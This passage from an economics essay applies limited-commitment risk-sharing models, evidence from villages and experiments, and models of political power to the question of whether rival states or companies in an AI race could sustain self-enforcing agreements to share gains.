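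The insurer funds these permanent increases by paying less at the start. Jeon, Koo and Park (2019), in *Optimal Insurance with Limited Commitment in a Finite Horizon*, describe earlier models in which a reliable insurer covers a customer whose income fluctuates around a rising trend. Payments to the customer start much lower than they would if both sides could commit, and they rise every time the customer's income reaches a new high.

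There is some evidence that real wages behave this way. If a wage never falls, it should depend more on the best job market since the worker was hired than on today's market. Beaudry and DiNardo found that wages respond much more strongly to the lowest unemployment rate since the worker was hired than earlier studies had generally found them to respond to current unemployment. If firms could also walk away, the highest unemployment rate since hiring should matter too, because firms would have cut wages in the slump. Thomas and Worrall report that Macis found this effect in Italian manufacturing in 2006, but that studies of American and British workers found it weak, missing or in the wrong direction. The evidence therefore better supports the model in which only workers can leave.

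One-sided commitment also changes the coin-toss example with square-root utility and a β of 0.5. Suppose only one party can commit, and the other loses the first toss and accepts 30% of the total. That party keeps getting 30% until it wins a toss. Its share then rises to 56.25%, the smallest constant share that keeps a winner in the agreement, and stays there whatever the later tosses, so neither party faces any more risk.

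### More than two parties

An AI race could have several serious competitors. Ligon and colleagues extend their rule to any number of households, provided they all have the same constant relative risk aversion. Logarithmic and square-root utility are two examples of utility functions with constant relative risk aversion. When a lucky household needs a larger share to stay in the agreement, every household that would stay anyway gives up the same proportion of its share.

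Suppose four parties have 25% each, and one of them makes a breakthrough and needs 40% to stay. The other three each drop to 20%. If a different party then needs 40%, the earlier winner falls from 40% to 30% and the remaining two fall from 20% to 15%, provided that nobody else would rather leave. The earlier winner still has twice as much as each of those two, but its lead over them has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 15.

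In this arrangement, a party's share falls only to give a larger share to another party that has succeeded, not as a punishment for bad luck. Each of the others gives up less when there are more of them. Still, a party that never has a breakthrough could see its share fall repeatedly, and it would keep the agreement only because its prospects alone were no better.

The parties can also be successive generations, as in *Intergenerational Insurance*. A young generation that finds its payment to the old too large can be promised more in its own old age, which the next generation has to finance. A shock to one generation therefore affects several later ones. The effect ends when a young generation is willing to join without a bigger promise, and promises then return to their lowest level. Successive governments could similarly pass on the costs of keeping an AI agreement.

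### What the rule implies for AI rivals

Of the models Ligon and colleagues discuss, the closest to an AI deal is one that Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Faruk Gul published in 1998. In it, two political parties take turns in power, and whichever is in power can divide a fixed pie as it likes. Ligon and colleagues show that their rule also covers this case. Each party's share reflects its past support as well as its current strength, so a party that has just lost power keeps more than its current strength alone would give it.

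A setting from the earlier comparison of discount factors illustrates what the rule would mean for a leader and a laggard. Two rivals with square-root utility are level in half of all periods, when each would have 50% of the gains on its own. In a quarter of periods A is ahead and could take everything, and in the remaining quarter B could. Each period's draw is independent of the last. An even split needs a β of about 0.74, but here the rivals' β is only 0.7.

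If they sign a 50:50 deal anyway, it will fail as soon as one of them gets ahead, because the leader would get about 2.36 in discounted utility from keeping the deal and about 2.41 from leaving. The best self-enforcing agreement instead gives the leader 55%, which is just enough to make it stay. The illustrative table follows A's share through six periods, starting from equal terms, and compares it with the best agreement that ignores history.

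| Period | Who is ahead | A's share alone | A's share under the best agreement | A's share if transfers ignore history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | A | 100% | 55% | 58% |
| 3 | Neither | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 | B | 0% | 45% | 42% |
| 5 | Neither | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 6 | A | 100% | 55% | 58% |

The laggard is guaranteed 45% under the best agreement, but only 42% if transfers ignore history. In exchange, it must keep accepting 45% after it catches up, until it takes the lead. The leader is willing to give up more in period 2 because it will still have an advantage in period 3.

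Letting transfers depend on history adds little to the rivals' welfare here. In the long run, they get about 99% of the gain from full insurance with or without it. The difference is larger if β is only 0.5. The leader then hands over about 20% under the best agreement and about 15% if transfers ignore history, and the rivals get 81% rather than 74% of the possible gain. At both discount factors, most of the benefit comes from letting the leader keep more than half, which makes the agreement self-enforcing when a 50:50 split wouldn't be.

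A fixed even split is the best agreement only if 50% is within the range for every state that could occur and the rivals started on equal terms. Either condition could easily fail. Very patient rivals with equal prospects would meet the first condition, but a rival that usually does better alone might refuse 50% even if it were very patient. A leader that expects to stay ahead would want more than the 55% in this example.

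The rivals could write these adjustments into the original deal, so that a new leader would know how much more it would get and wouldn't have to threaten to leave to get it. They would first have to agree on how to measure who is ahead and what a leader could get on its own. A leader would have reason to exaggerate that value, since a better outside option entitles it to a larger share, and a laggard would have reason to dispute it.

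## Evidence from villages and experiments

Nobody has yet observed AI rivals keeping or breaking a sharing agreement. Most of the evidence on limited commitment comes from farming villages, where harvests often fail and few people can take a neighbour to court. Researchers usually start by testing whether a village insures its members fully. If it does, a household's consumption should follow the village's total consumption and shouldn't respond to the household's own income. The economist Robert Townsend ran this test on Indian villages in 1994. The full-insurance model fit the data reasonably well, but households still consumed somewhat more when their own income was high. Ligon and colleagues list similar findings from Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Thailand. Limited commitment would produce this kind of partial insurance, but so could other problems.

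### Three Indian villages

Ligon and colleagues tested whether limited commitment was responsible by trying to predict individual households' consumption. They used a survey that followed 34 households in Aurepalle, 36 in Shirapur and 36 in Kanzara, all in southern India, from 1976 to 1981. They compared four models: no insurance, full insurance, Coate and Ravallion's model, in which transfers don't depend on history, and their own model, in which transfers do.

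For their own model, they took a household's actual consumption in the first year as its starting terms. They then applied the interval rule to the incomes recorded in the survey to predict consumption in later years. They used a computer to search for the risk aversion, discount factor and direct penalty that gave the smallest prediction errors. To keep the calculation manageable, they treated the rest of the village as each household's single partner. They also ignored savings, which is a large simplification, since recorded village income was between 1.2 and 2.9 times consumption.

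In the table, scores closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Model | Aurepalle | Shirapur | Kanzara |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | −207.0 | −197.7 | −153.5 |
| Full insurance | −95.0 | −76.4 | −30.6 |
| Transfers without memory | −65.1 | −70.2 | −13.2 |
| Transfers with memory | −64.1 | −63.2 | −6.3 |

Both limited-commitment models score better than full insurance in every village. Adding memory improves the score in Shirapur and Kanzara but hardly at all in Aurepalle. Some of the improvement comes from each model in the table having one more adjustable parameter than the model above it. Ligon and colleagues don't treat the scores as a formal test.

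The estimates of risk aversion are perhaps more convincing. Relative risk aversion is 0.5 for square-root utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. To fit the full-insurance model to the data, Ligon and colleagues needed a value of 26.6 in Aurepalle and 0.01 in Kanzara, and it is hard to believe that farmers in two Indian villages differ that much. With the limited-commitment model, the estimates were all close to 1.5.

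They fitted the model with memory twice, first to each household's consumption and then to changes in each household's share of the village total, and got quite different results. Each cell below gives the values for Aurepalle, Shirapur and Kanzara, in that order.

| | Fitted to consumption levels | Fitted to changes in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk aversion | 1.54, 1.50, 1.44 | 0.95, 0.84, 0.84 |
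| Discount factor β | 0.70, 0.71, 0.95 | 0.85, 0.95, 0.94 |
| Direct penalty per year, in utility | 0.005, 0.008, 0.017 | 0.001, 0.000, 0.000 |

The second version explains well how consumption responds to income. When a household's share of village income rose by 10 percentage points, its share of consumption rose by about 2.8 points in Aurepalle, 1.2 in Shirapur and 1.3 in Kanzara. The model predicted about 1.3 points in all three, which is right for two villages but less than half the observed figure for Aurepalle. Ligon and colleagues also found that the difference between actual and predicted consumption was almost unrelated to income. They conclude that limited commitment can fully explain the response that Townsend had found.

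But the same version predicts much more inequality than there was. In particular, richer households consumed less than it predicted. The first version gets the distribution of consumption roughly right but predicts that consumption will barely respond to income. No single set of parameter values fits both the distribution and the response to income. Ligon and colleagues suggest that richer households may be more risk-averse than they assumed, that large households may live more cheaply per person, or that savings may matter after all.

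This failure limits what we can learn about penalties. In the first version, breaking an agreement is as bad for a household as losing 12%, 16% or 21% of its consumption every year, depending on the village. In the second, the household loses almost nothing beyond the insurance. So we can't tell from the villages whether people keep paying because they want help later or because breaking a promise carries its own penalty. An AI leader that never expected to need help would have only the second reason.

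### Relatives and contracts

People may also help each other because they care. Ligon and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig, who added altruism to the model and tested it on data from India and Pakistan. They checked whether households that had already received a lot received less now, as they should if limited commitment matters. They found that limited commitment greatly restricts transfers and that altruism loosens the restriction. A lucky household that cares about its neighbour loses less by giving, so it has less reason to leave the arrangement.

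Relatives seem to insure each other well. In *Heterogeneity and Risk Sharing in Village Economies*, Chiappori, Samphantharak and colleagues could not reject full insurance among Thai households with relatives in the same village. This may reflect altruism, but relatives who cheat may also be easier to punish than strangers. A study of Philippine rice farmers that Ligon and colleagues cite found that farmers shared risk within networks of friends and family, but found little evidence that altruism was the motive. Families are probably a poor guide to how well rival governments could insure each other, because those governments can expect little altruism from one another.

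Villagers can also put part of a deal in an enforceable contract and leave the rest informal. Dubois, Jullien and Magnac (2008), in *Formal and Informal Risk Sharing in LDCs*, studied this mixture in Pakistani villages. They found that the temptation to leave the deal sometimes limits the informal part, and that households use formal contracts to make this happen less often. Two AI companies under the same legal system could copy this mixture more easily than two states could.

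### An experiment that changes commitment

Barr (2003), in *Risk Pooling, Commitment, and Information*, ran an experiment with 678 people in 23 Zimbabwean villages to test what happens when people become more or less able to bind themselves, which surveys can't show directly. Each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 100 Zimbabwean dollars to an even chance of 400 or nothing. A day's casual labour paid about 200 at the time. Players played their gambles by guessing which hand held a blue counter.

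The next day they played again. In three villages the game stayed the same. In the other twenty, players had a day to form groups that would split all their winnings equally. Barr varied whether they could leave a group after seeing the result of their own gamble.

| | Nobody could leave | Players could leave in secret | Players could leave in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 216 | 157 | 183 |
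| Joined a group | 69% | 41% | About a third |
| Largest group | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Winners who left their group | Not possible | 7 of 32 | 1 of 34 |

Binding commitment led players to share much more and to take more risk. Over a quarter chose one of the two riskiest gambles when nobody could leave, compared with 10% to 13% in the other villages.

The winners' behaviour is harder to explain with the theory. There was no third round, so a selfish winner who could leave in secret had nothing to gain within the game by staying. Yet 25 of 32 stayed. They may have cared about their partners or felt bound by their word, and some may have worried that the neighbours would find out. They had also chosen their partners, so people whom nobody trusted may never have joined a group. When leaving meant raising a hand in front of the whole meeting, all but one winner stayed. Public embarrassment acted as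 a direct penalty, without a court or future round to enforce the agreement.

Exposing cheats didn't encourage more people to share, though Barr had expected it to. Players joined groups at similar rates whether leaving was secret or public, and the groups were smaller when it was public. Barr suggests that people stayed out because they feared the shame of giving in to temptation, or a quarrel with somebody who did. If states react similarly, strict public verification could make signatories more likely to keep an AI agreement but reduce the number who sign.

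The experiment seems to reflect real life to some extent. In four of the five villages where Barr could check, the groups resembled the networks in which households actually helped each other, although the match was statistically significant only at the 10% level. But the stakes were small, since the most anyone could win on a gamble was about two days' wages.

### Broken promises or hidden luck?

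Insurance can also fail because people hide their good luck. Ligon and Schechter (2019), in *Structural experimentation to distinguish between models of risk sharing with frictions*, tried to separate this problem from limited commitment in 15 villages in Paraguay. They gave 371 people 14,000 guaraníes each, a little less than a day's farm wage, and let them send any part of it to another household. The researchers doubled whatever a player sent and added a random amount.

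Each player made the decision four times. The recipient was either a random household or one that the player chose, and the players knew whether the researchers would later reveal who had sent the money.

If limited commitment is the problem, players should send more when they can choose the recipient, because they can pick someone who won't use the money to bargain for better terms. If hidden investment is the problem, they should send more when others will learn who sent it. Under full insurance, neither should change how much they send.

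| Average amount sent, in guaraníes | Random recipient | Chosen recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Sender stays anonymous | 5,084 | 5,394 |
| Researchers reveal the sender | 5,466 | 5,927 |

Both changes raised the amount, so none of the three explanations fits the villages as a whole. Ligon and Schechter also tested each village separately, adding answers from people who only said what they would have done. They rejected full insurance in ten villages, limited commitment in nine and hidden investment in two. Hidden investment did best, but each village had only 25 to 45 people, so failing to reject an explanation is weak support for it. Full insurance looks worse than the number of rejections suggests, because fully insured players should have sent everything, and the actual average was around 40%.

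Survey data from rural Thailand also count against limited commitment. In *Distinguishing Barriers to Insurance in Thai Villages*, Kinnan (2022) compared explanations for incomplete insurance by how a household's past helps to predict its consumption. Under the interval rule, the terms that the parties set last period contain everything relevant about the past, so older information shouldn't improve the prediction unless people hide their income. Kinnan rejected both limited commitment and moral hazard, in which insured people may make less effort when nobody can observe it. This left hidden income, the third explanation that Kinnan considered.

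The answer probably differs from place to place. Ligon and Schechter cite experiments in India and Colombia in which both problems seemed to matter. In *Risk Sharing, Commitment Constraints, and Self-Help Groups*, Attanasio, Kochar and colleagues studied a lending programme that reached villages in the Indian state of Bihar in random order. The programme didn't improve risk sharing overall, but it did significantly in some regions, and they attribute this to groups that worked well. It would be unwise to assume that hiding is the lesser problem for AI rivals, since even neighbours who can look at each other's fields seem to hide something.

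### The wrong response to gains and losses

The most damaging criticism of the standard model concerns its predictions for whole villages. When a lucky household needs a larger share to stay in the arrangement, every household that would stay anyway gives up the same proportion of its own share, however bad its harvest was. In a village of 34 households, that proportion is small, so a household's consumption should jump after a large gain but hardly react to a loss.

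Bold and Broer (2015), in *Risk-Sharing in Village Economies Revisited*, looked for this pattern in the same three Indian villages and didn't find it. After they removed changes that affected the whole village, the standard model with ordinary preferences predicted that the variance of consumption growth would be 55 to 62 times as large for households whose income had risen as for the rest. In the data, it was 0.60 to 0.75 times as large. If anything, households were slightly worse insured against losses than against gains.

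The problem appears quickly as a group grows. With two households, whatever one gains the other loses, so the response has to be symmetric. In Bold and Broer's simulations, the response stays roughly symmetric with three households and becomes very lopsided with more. The criticism therefore raises doubts about using the model for a large group, but not for a deal between two states.

Bold and Broer's answer is that villagers can leave together. In the standard model, a household that breaks its promise never shares with anyone again. Bold points out in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* that this threat isn't believable when there are more than two parties, because those who leave can keep insuring each other. An agreement is coalition-proof if no subgroup would do better by leaving together. The subgroup's own agreement must also be coalition-proof,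 since otherwise its threat to leave wouldn't be believable.

This limits the size of a group. Each new member reduces risk by less than the one before, but lucky members still have to help the unlucky ones. Beyond some size, the lucky members do better by leaving and insuring only each other. The table shows the results for Aurepalle, using the preferences Bold and Broer chose to best match the average amount of insurance.

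| Aurepalle | Data | Households leave alone | Subgroups can leave together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of insurance group | – | 34 | 4 |
| Relative risk aversion | – | 0.1 | 4 |
| Discount factor β | – | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Change in consumption when income rises 1% | 0.21% | 0.31% | 0.23% |
| Variance of consumption growth, gains relative to the rest | 0.75 | 35 | 1.02 |

The other two villages gave similar results, also with groups of four. When Bold and Broer required the standard model to match the response to gains and losses as well, its best fit predicted full insurance, which the data clearly rule out. Allowing subgroups to leave let the model match the symmetry of that response while still fitting the other features of the data.

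The fix requires a relative risk aversion between 4 and 7, well above most estimates. With logarithmic utility and a β of 0.9, the largest stable group in the model is a pair, and consumption responds to income two to three times as strongly as it actually did. Bold and Broer defend the high values with a bet that has an even chance of paying $1 or $2. At the top of their range, a farmer would give up 25% of the bet's average value to avoid the risk, not far above the 13% to 22% that researchers have measured in Chile and Ethiopia. In the standard model, a farmer with a risk aversion of 0.3 would give up only 1.6%, which seems less plausible for people this poor. Bold and Broer also had to simplify heavily to compute the answer, so the exact group size is less certain than the finding that groups are small.

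Bold cites several earlier studies that also point to small groups, in which people shared risk within extended families and informal networks but not across the whole community. Joint exit could also help explain Kinnan's result. Bold shows that when subgroups can leave, past terms still affect what a lucky household gets, whereas under the standard rule the past stops mattering as soon as a household is tempted to leave.

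Outside help can shrink the groups further. In VoxEU's *Economic risk sharing revisited*, Bold and Broer consider a tax that redistributes income and so insures everybody a little. As the tax rises from zero to 10%, the predicted group size in Kanzara falls from four households to three, and private insurance falls too. An international fund that rescued whoever lost the AI race might similarly weaken the rivals' reasons to insure each other.

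### Several AI developers

An AI agreement with three or more members faces the same danger. Suppose three developers with square-root utility and a β of 0.78 share their gains equally. Each has an independent 50% chance of earning 1 unit per period and otherwise earns nothing. A developer's average utility per period is 0.50 alone, 0.60 in a pair and 0.65 in the group of three.

When two of the three developers succeed and the third fails, an even split gives each two thirds of a unit. A successful developer that left alone would gain 0.18 in utility today but lose future insurance worth 0.52, so it stays. If the two successful developers left together, each would gain the same 0.18 but lose only 0.16, because they could still insure each other. Their agreement as a pair would hold, so their threat to leave is credible and the even three-way split can't be sustained.

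The third developer can save the deal by accepting less. If terms can't depend on history, the other two would let it have at most about 29% of the total when it alone has failed, instead of 33%. That is a small concession, but it assumes that the other two gain nothing from leaving except what they would otherwise give the third. If they could also combine their chips and research to pull further ahead, the third developer would have to accept even less or find another way to keep them in the deal.

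Joint exit is less of a threat if one of the leaders is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage over the other, because each would have to trust its partner to keep sharing after winning. The original agreement has the same problem. But a leader who expects to gain that advantage would also be more tempted to leave alone, so the laggard is little safer.

It isn't clear whether a laggard should want more members in the agreement. Extra members spread the risk, but they also create more subgroups that could leave. Fitzsimons, Malde and Vera-Hernández (2017), in *Group Size and the Efficiency of Informal Risk Sharing*, show that in theory the net effect on insurance could be positive or negative. Armstrong (2026), in *An ergodic theorem for multi-period mutual insurance*, studies very large pools with independent risks and a fixed end date, and proves that if members in the same position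 can leave together, elaborate long-term promises do no better than contracts that look one period ahead. An AI race has far too few members for the theorem to apply directly, but it suggests that adding signatories wouldn't let rivals rely on long-term promises to stop groups from leaving.

### From villages to states and companies

The village evidence is most relevant to a race in which the lead keeps changing hands. A farmer who refuses to help this year will face the same neighbours next year, with a new harvest at risk. Companies that release competing models every few months are in a somewhat similar position, as are states that expect to compete over many generations of technology. The methods also work outside farming. *Digital Safety Nets* (Karaivanov, Mojon and colleagues, 2026) compares limited commitment, private information and transaction costs as obstacles to insurance for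 Thai households and Spanish firms, and estimates large gains from better insurance despite these obstacles.

The numbers don't transfer as easily, and these studies are not a sound basis for choosing a discount factor for the United States or China. Even within one dataset, Ligon and colleagues' estimates of the discount factor β run from 0.70 to 0.95, depending on the village and on what they used the model to explain. Ligon and Schechter report that people in Paraguay who were asked to wait a month for a hypothetical payment demanded an average return of 400%.

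The stakes also differ. A good harvest lets a household eat better for a year, but its neighbours keep their land and can still refuse to help it later. An AI leader might be able to remove its rival's ability to retaliate or recover, which would eliminate the prospect of future exchange that holds a village agreement together.

Income advantages in these villages are also temporary. Bold and Broer estimate that 61% to 77% of an unusual gain or loss in income carries over to the next year, so more than half of any advantage is gone after three years. Lucky households could therefore expect to need their neighbours again fairly soon.

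## How the expected length of a lead limits the share

An AI lead could last much longer than the benefits of a good harvest, so political parties may be a better comparison than farmers. A party in government can stay ahead for years and can decide how much the opposition gets. Economists who used limited commitment to study parties that alternate in power found that how long a lead lasts strongly affects how much the leader will share.

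### Parties that take turns in power

Dixit, Grossman and Gul developed the model of two parties that take turns dividing a fixed pie, which Ligon and colleagues' interval rule also covers. They first set it out in *A Theory of Political Compromise* (1998) and published it as *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000). The parties' strength varies randomly, for example between a slim majority and a landslide. A party that breaks the agreement takes the whole pie while it holds power but gets nothing while its rival does.

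Under the best agreement, a party's share can fall only when its rival is in power. While the party itself is in power, its share rises only if it becomes so strong that it would otherwise take everything. The share of a party in power can therefore depend on the strongest position it has held since it last came to power, as well as on its position today.

*Political Economy Lecture Notes*, which works through the same model, connects this to the length of a lead. If a party that is far ahead can't lose power without first being narrowly ahead, the agreement must give it at least as much when it is far ahead as when it is narrowly ahead.

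A leader that expects to stay ahead for longer can share much less. Suppose each party can be narrowly or far ahead, with a 5% chance in each period of moving one step in each available direction. Both parties have square-root utility and a discount factor β of 0.9. A unit of utility received when a party first loses the lead is worth 0.08 today if that party is far ahead and 0.26 if it is narrowly ahead. In the best agreement, the laggard gets 27% of the pie when the leader is narrowly ahead and 5.5% when the leader is far ahead.

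The ratchet then makes things worse for the laggard, because its share stays at 5.5% even if the lead narrows again. The share rises only when the laggard takes power itself, at which point it jumps to 73%.

Dixit, Grossman and Gul also examined rules that require a supermajority to change the division. Such rules are meant to protect the weaker party, but they can reduce compromise. A party that seizes the whole pie while it has a supermajority can keep it until its rival wins a supermajority, which may take much longer than winning a simple majority. Punishment for breach therefore comes later and is less of a deterrent. An AI treaty that required both sides to consent to any change could have the same flaw, because it might protect a share that one side had already seized.

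The model also assumes that how the pie is divided doesn't affect who holds power next. This may be the least realistic assumption for AI, since a leader that kept everything might be able to use it to make its lead permanent.

### Why lasting power makes sharing harder

Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011), in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, studied more directly how long a group holds power. Their model has any number of groups. In each period, every group decides how much to work, and then the group in power divides what they have all produced. After a breach, the groups out of power stop working, because the group in power would take whatever they produced.

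The set of self-enforcing full-insurance agreements provably shrinks as power becomes more durable. The groups also need to be more patient to sustain any such agreement.

The reason is the participation constraint. Under full insurance, a group consumes the same amount whether or not it is in power, so only the value of breaking the agreement depends on how long power lasts. A group that seizes everything benefits only while it stays in power. For example, with two groups, a β of 0.95 and future periods weighted by their discounted value, a group that breaks the agreement while in power can expect to hold power for 51% of its future if it has a 60% chance of keeping power each period. This rises to 58% if the chance is 90%, and to 86% if it is 99%.

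When full insurance isn't possible, the best agreement has the groups out of power work less than would otherwise be efficient. This leaves the group in power less to seize, and the first small cut in output does society almost no harm because the last bit of work was barely worth the effort. AI rivals could do something similar by limiting how much wealth a leader could seize, although they would then have less to share.

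Acemoglu and colleagues found that whether a group in power benefits from durable power depends on its existing deal. They compared outcomes for two groups when the one in power has a 60% or a 90% chance of keeping it each period. A group in power with a poor deal does better at 90%, because it can demand more. A group in power with a good deal does worse at 90%, because although it doesn't want to leave the agreement today, its rival's power will also be durable when the rival eventually takes over, and the rival will then demand more.

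Before the groups know which of them will be in power, both prefer the 60% chance. Two AI rivals with equal prospects would have reason to agree early on measures that keep leads short, such as sharing research. Once one of them is ahead, they may no longer both want this. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that societies have a strong tendency to adopt rules that make power change hands more often.

### The case for stable rulers

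Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, argued the opposite, that rulers behave better when they expect to stay. He compared roving bandits, who steal and move on, with a stationary bandit, who settles down and taxes the same people every year. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed, although he stole from them continuously.

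A stationary bandit leaves people enough to make work and investment worthwhile, because he will tax what they produce. If he cares only about the next year, he gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. Olson therefore thought that subjects had a good reason to wish their king a long life. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) argue that a ruler's "encompassing" stake in the productivity of his territory limits how much he takes from it.

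The two arguments make different assumptions about what happens to a ruler who loses power. Olson's ruler benefits from the country's output only while he rules, so a short reign gives him little reason for restraint. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a group that loses power still works and consumes, and the agreement can reward it for its earlier restraint. Acemoglu and colleagues trace the case for turnover back to Aristotle, who described one aspect of liberty as "being ruled and ruling in turn."

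If an AI leader is likely to lose its lead, that gives it a reason to share only if it expects to still exist afterwards and receive a share in return. A large state usually would. A company might go bankrupt or sell itself to its rival, and a president who shares under the agreement may leave office long before the country needs anything back.

Olson's argument suggests a different kind of protection for the laggard. A leader that profits from the laggard's economy has a reason not to ruin it, and that reason gets stronger as the lead gets longer. But Olson expects a ruler in this position to take as much as he can without reducing his own total revenue, so the laggard is not guaranteed a share. Even this protection would weaken if AI could do all the work the laggard's people do.

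Frequent turnover can make compromise harder when whoever is in power can spend at a successor's expense. In the model of *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise*, stronger competition between parties makes compromise easier as long as governments can't issue debt. If they can, strong competition may make compromise impossible to sustain. An AI leader that expected to fall behind soon might similarly use up shared resources while it still controlled them.

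### How likely a reversal has to be

A simple version of these models can be used to calculate the largest share that a leader would keep giving up. The figures below are illustrative. Two rivals divide a total of 1 every year. Without an agreement, the leader gets 0.9 and the laggard gets 0.1. Each year they swap places with probability q, the loss probability, so a lead lasts 1/q years on average. The agreement guarantees the same share to whichever rival is behind.

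Let L be the utility that the leader gives up by paying for a year, and G the utility that the laggard gains by being paid for a year. A leader that keeps the agreement pays until it loses its lead, and then receives payments until it regains it. At that point it is back where it started, so we only need to compare these two spells. They have the same expected length, but the second starts later, so the leader discounts it. It will pay as long as:

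L ÷ G ≤ βq ÷ (1 − β + βq)

The right side is the value today of one unit of utility that the leader will receive when it first loses its lead. With β = 0.95 and q = 2%, this value is about 0.28, so the leader will give up at most about 0.28 units of utility a year in exchange for 1 unit a year when it is behind.

This is the same calculation as in Kocherlakota's coin-toss example, except that the winner there has an even chance of losing its position in the next period. If utility is the square root of consumption, β and q are both 0.5, and the loser would otherwise have nothing, the condition gives the same 36% limit as that example.

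The table shows the largest guaranteed share, up to an even split, for rivals with logarithmic utility. The laggard would get 10% without any agreement, so an entry of 10% means the leader hands over nothing.

| Loss probability q, per year | Average length of a lead | Share if β = 0.95 | Share if β = 0.9 | Share if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 100 years | 18% | 10% | 10% |
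| 2% | 50 years | 37% | 17% | 10% |
| 3% | 33 years | 50% | 27% | 10% |
| 5% | 20 years | 50% | 43% | 19% |
| 10% | 10 years | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| 15% | 7 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With a β of 0.95, the rivals can sustain an even split if q is at least about 3.0%. At that threshold, a lead lasts 33 years on average, and a leader has only about a one-in-four chance of falling behind within ten years. The leader is still willing to keep sharing because it would lose so much if it fell behind.

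As q falls below 3%, the share drops quickly, to about 37% at 2% and 18% at 1%. Once q is below about 0.66%, the laggard gets only what it would have had anyway. If q is zero, the right side of the condition is also zero, and the leader will not pay, however patient it is.

Less patient rivals need leads to be much shorter. At a β of 0.8, an even split requires a q of about 14%. A party with this β values a benefit ten years away at about a tenth of its worth today, compared with 60% for a party with a β of 0.95. A government that rarely looks beyond the next election might be closer to 0.8, in which case a lead that lasted 50 years on average would support no sharing.

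These figures assume that the total stays constant, but AI could make it grow very fast. With logarithmic utility, steady growth makes no difference, because doubling the total adds the same amount to the value of every share. With square-root utility, growth makes future insurance more valuable. If the laggard would otherwise have nothing and β is 0.95, an even split requires a q of about 3.7% without growth, but only about 0.26% with 10% annual growth. Growth has the opposite effect on parties that are more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies, because they expect to be so rich later that losing part of their wealth would matter less to them. With a relative risk aversion of 2 and the 90:10 split, 10% growth raises the required q from about 0.7% to 2.0%.

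### When the loser would have nothing

A decisive strategic advantage would leave the laggard with much less than 10%. With logarithmic utility, this makes the agreement easier to sustain, because falling behind would be worse for the leader. Logarithmic utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so if the laggard would have nothing, any chance of a reversal, however small, is enough to make the leader accept an even split.

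Logarithmic utility implies that a leader with a one-in-a-billion chance of falling behind each year would give away half of everything, which is hard to believe. The result comes from the shape of the logarithm near zero, and square-root utility gives a very different answer. The table shows the smallest yearly q that sustains an even split when β is 0.95.

| Split if each goes it alone | Logarithmic utility | Square-root utility |
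|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| 99:1 | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| 99.99:0.01 | 0.47% | 3.8% |
| 100:0 | Any chance above zero | 3.7% |

The third row is close to Forethought's example, in which the winner has 10,000 units and the loser has 1. The required q differs by a factor of eight depending on the utility function, and we have no good way to tell which function is closer to a government's preferences. The government would have to compare losing 99% of its resources with losing 99.99%, and no great power has had to make that choice about AI.

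If the laggard would otherwise have nothing, a leader with square-root utility will share something at any q above zero, but it may be very little. At a β of 0.95, the laggard's largest share is about 26% if q is 2%, 10% if q is 1%, 3% if q is 0.5%, and 0.14% if q is 0.1%. Even a 3% share would be valuable to a party that would otherwise have nothing, so a fairly durable lead may still leave room for a useful promise.

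### Leads that might become permanent

The condition assumes that the lead can always change hands again. In an AI race, it might change hands several times until one rival gains an advantage that nobody can overturn. If everyone knows in advance which lead will be the last, the agreement unravels, as it does with any known end date.

The agreement doesn't unravel if nobody knows when a lead will become permanent, but the leader will share less. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that the current leader's advantage becomes permanent, whether or not it has kept the agreement. The rivals then discount the future more heavily, as if the discount factor β had fallen from 0.95 to about 0.90. With logarithmic utility and the 90:10 split, the yearly chance of a reversal needed for an even split rises from 3.0% to about 6.2%. If the yearly chance of a permanent lead is 10%, the required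 chance of a reversal rises to about 9.8%.

A leader that might not survive losing its lead is in a similar position. If a fallen leader has only a 50% chance of remaining an independent party that can collect, an even split requires a q of about 14% instead of 3.0%. Olson's worry about short reigns applies here, because a higher q gives the leader more reason to share only if it would survive losing the lead.

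### How long could an AI lead last?

Some analysts expect AI leads to fade as rivals copy the leader and catch up, as they have with earlier technologies. Others expect a leader to use its AI to build better AI and pull further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a model, built at the research organisation RAND, of when each would happen. The model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can replace human workers at any task.

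The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and their hardware for running it. Some versions also track a gap in other capital. The model assumes that AGI works reliably and never escapes human control. The leader begins with a temporary lead in AI quality, use and hardware, and the model calculates what happens over the next 20 years.

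Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage if it reinforces itself, so that the follower can't restore the balance in any useful amount of time. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, it concerns relative wealth and doesn't imply that the leader could impose its will by force.

The leader can pull away most directly if better AI speeds up further AI research, because the technology gap then widens by itself. The leader can also pull away when knowledge spreads fairly quickly, because using AI widely can produce data and experience that improve it, and better AI is then worth using more widely. In one of Sytsma's examples, this loop is strong enough to make the leader's advantage grow even though each gap would halve about every three and a half years if left alone. The leader can also spend its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it run more AI and earn still more. A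 shortage of hardware slows the leader at first, but can later protect its lead if it can afford to build capacity faster than the follower.

Nobody knows how strong these effects will be, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about 21% of the runs, the gap would eventually close. In about 28%, the gap was self-reinforcing but still fairly small after 20 years, with the leader's income about 30% higher on average. In the remaining 51%, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's.

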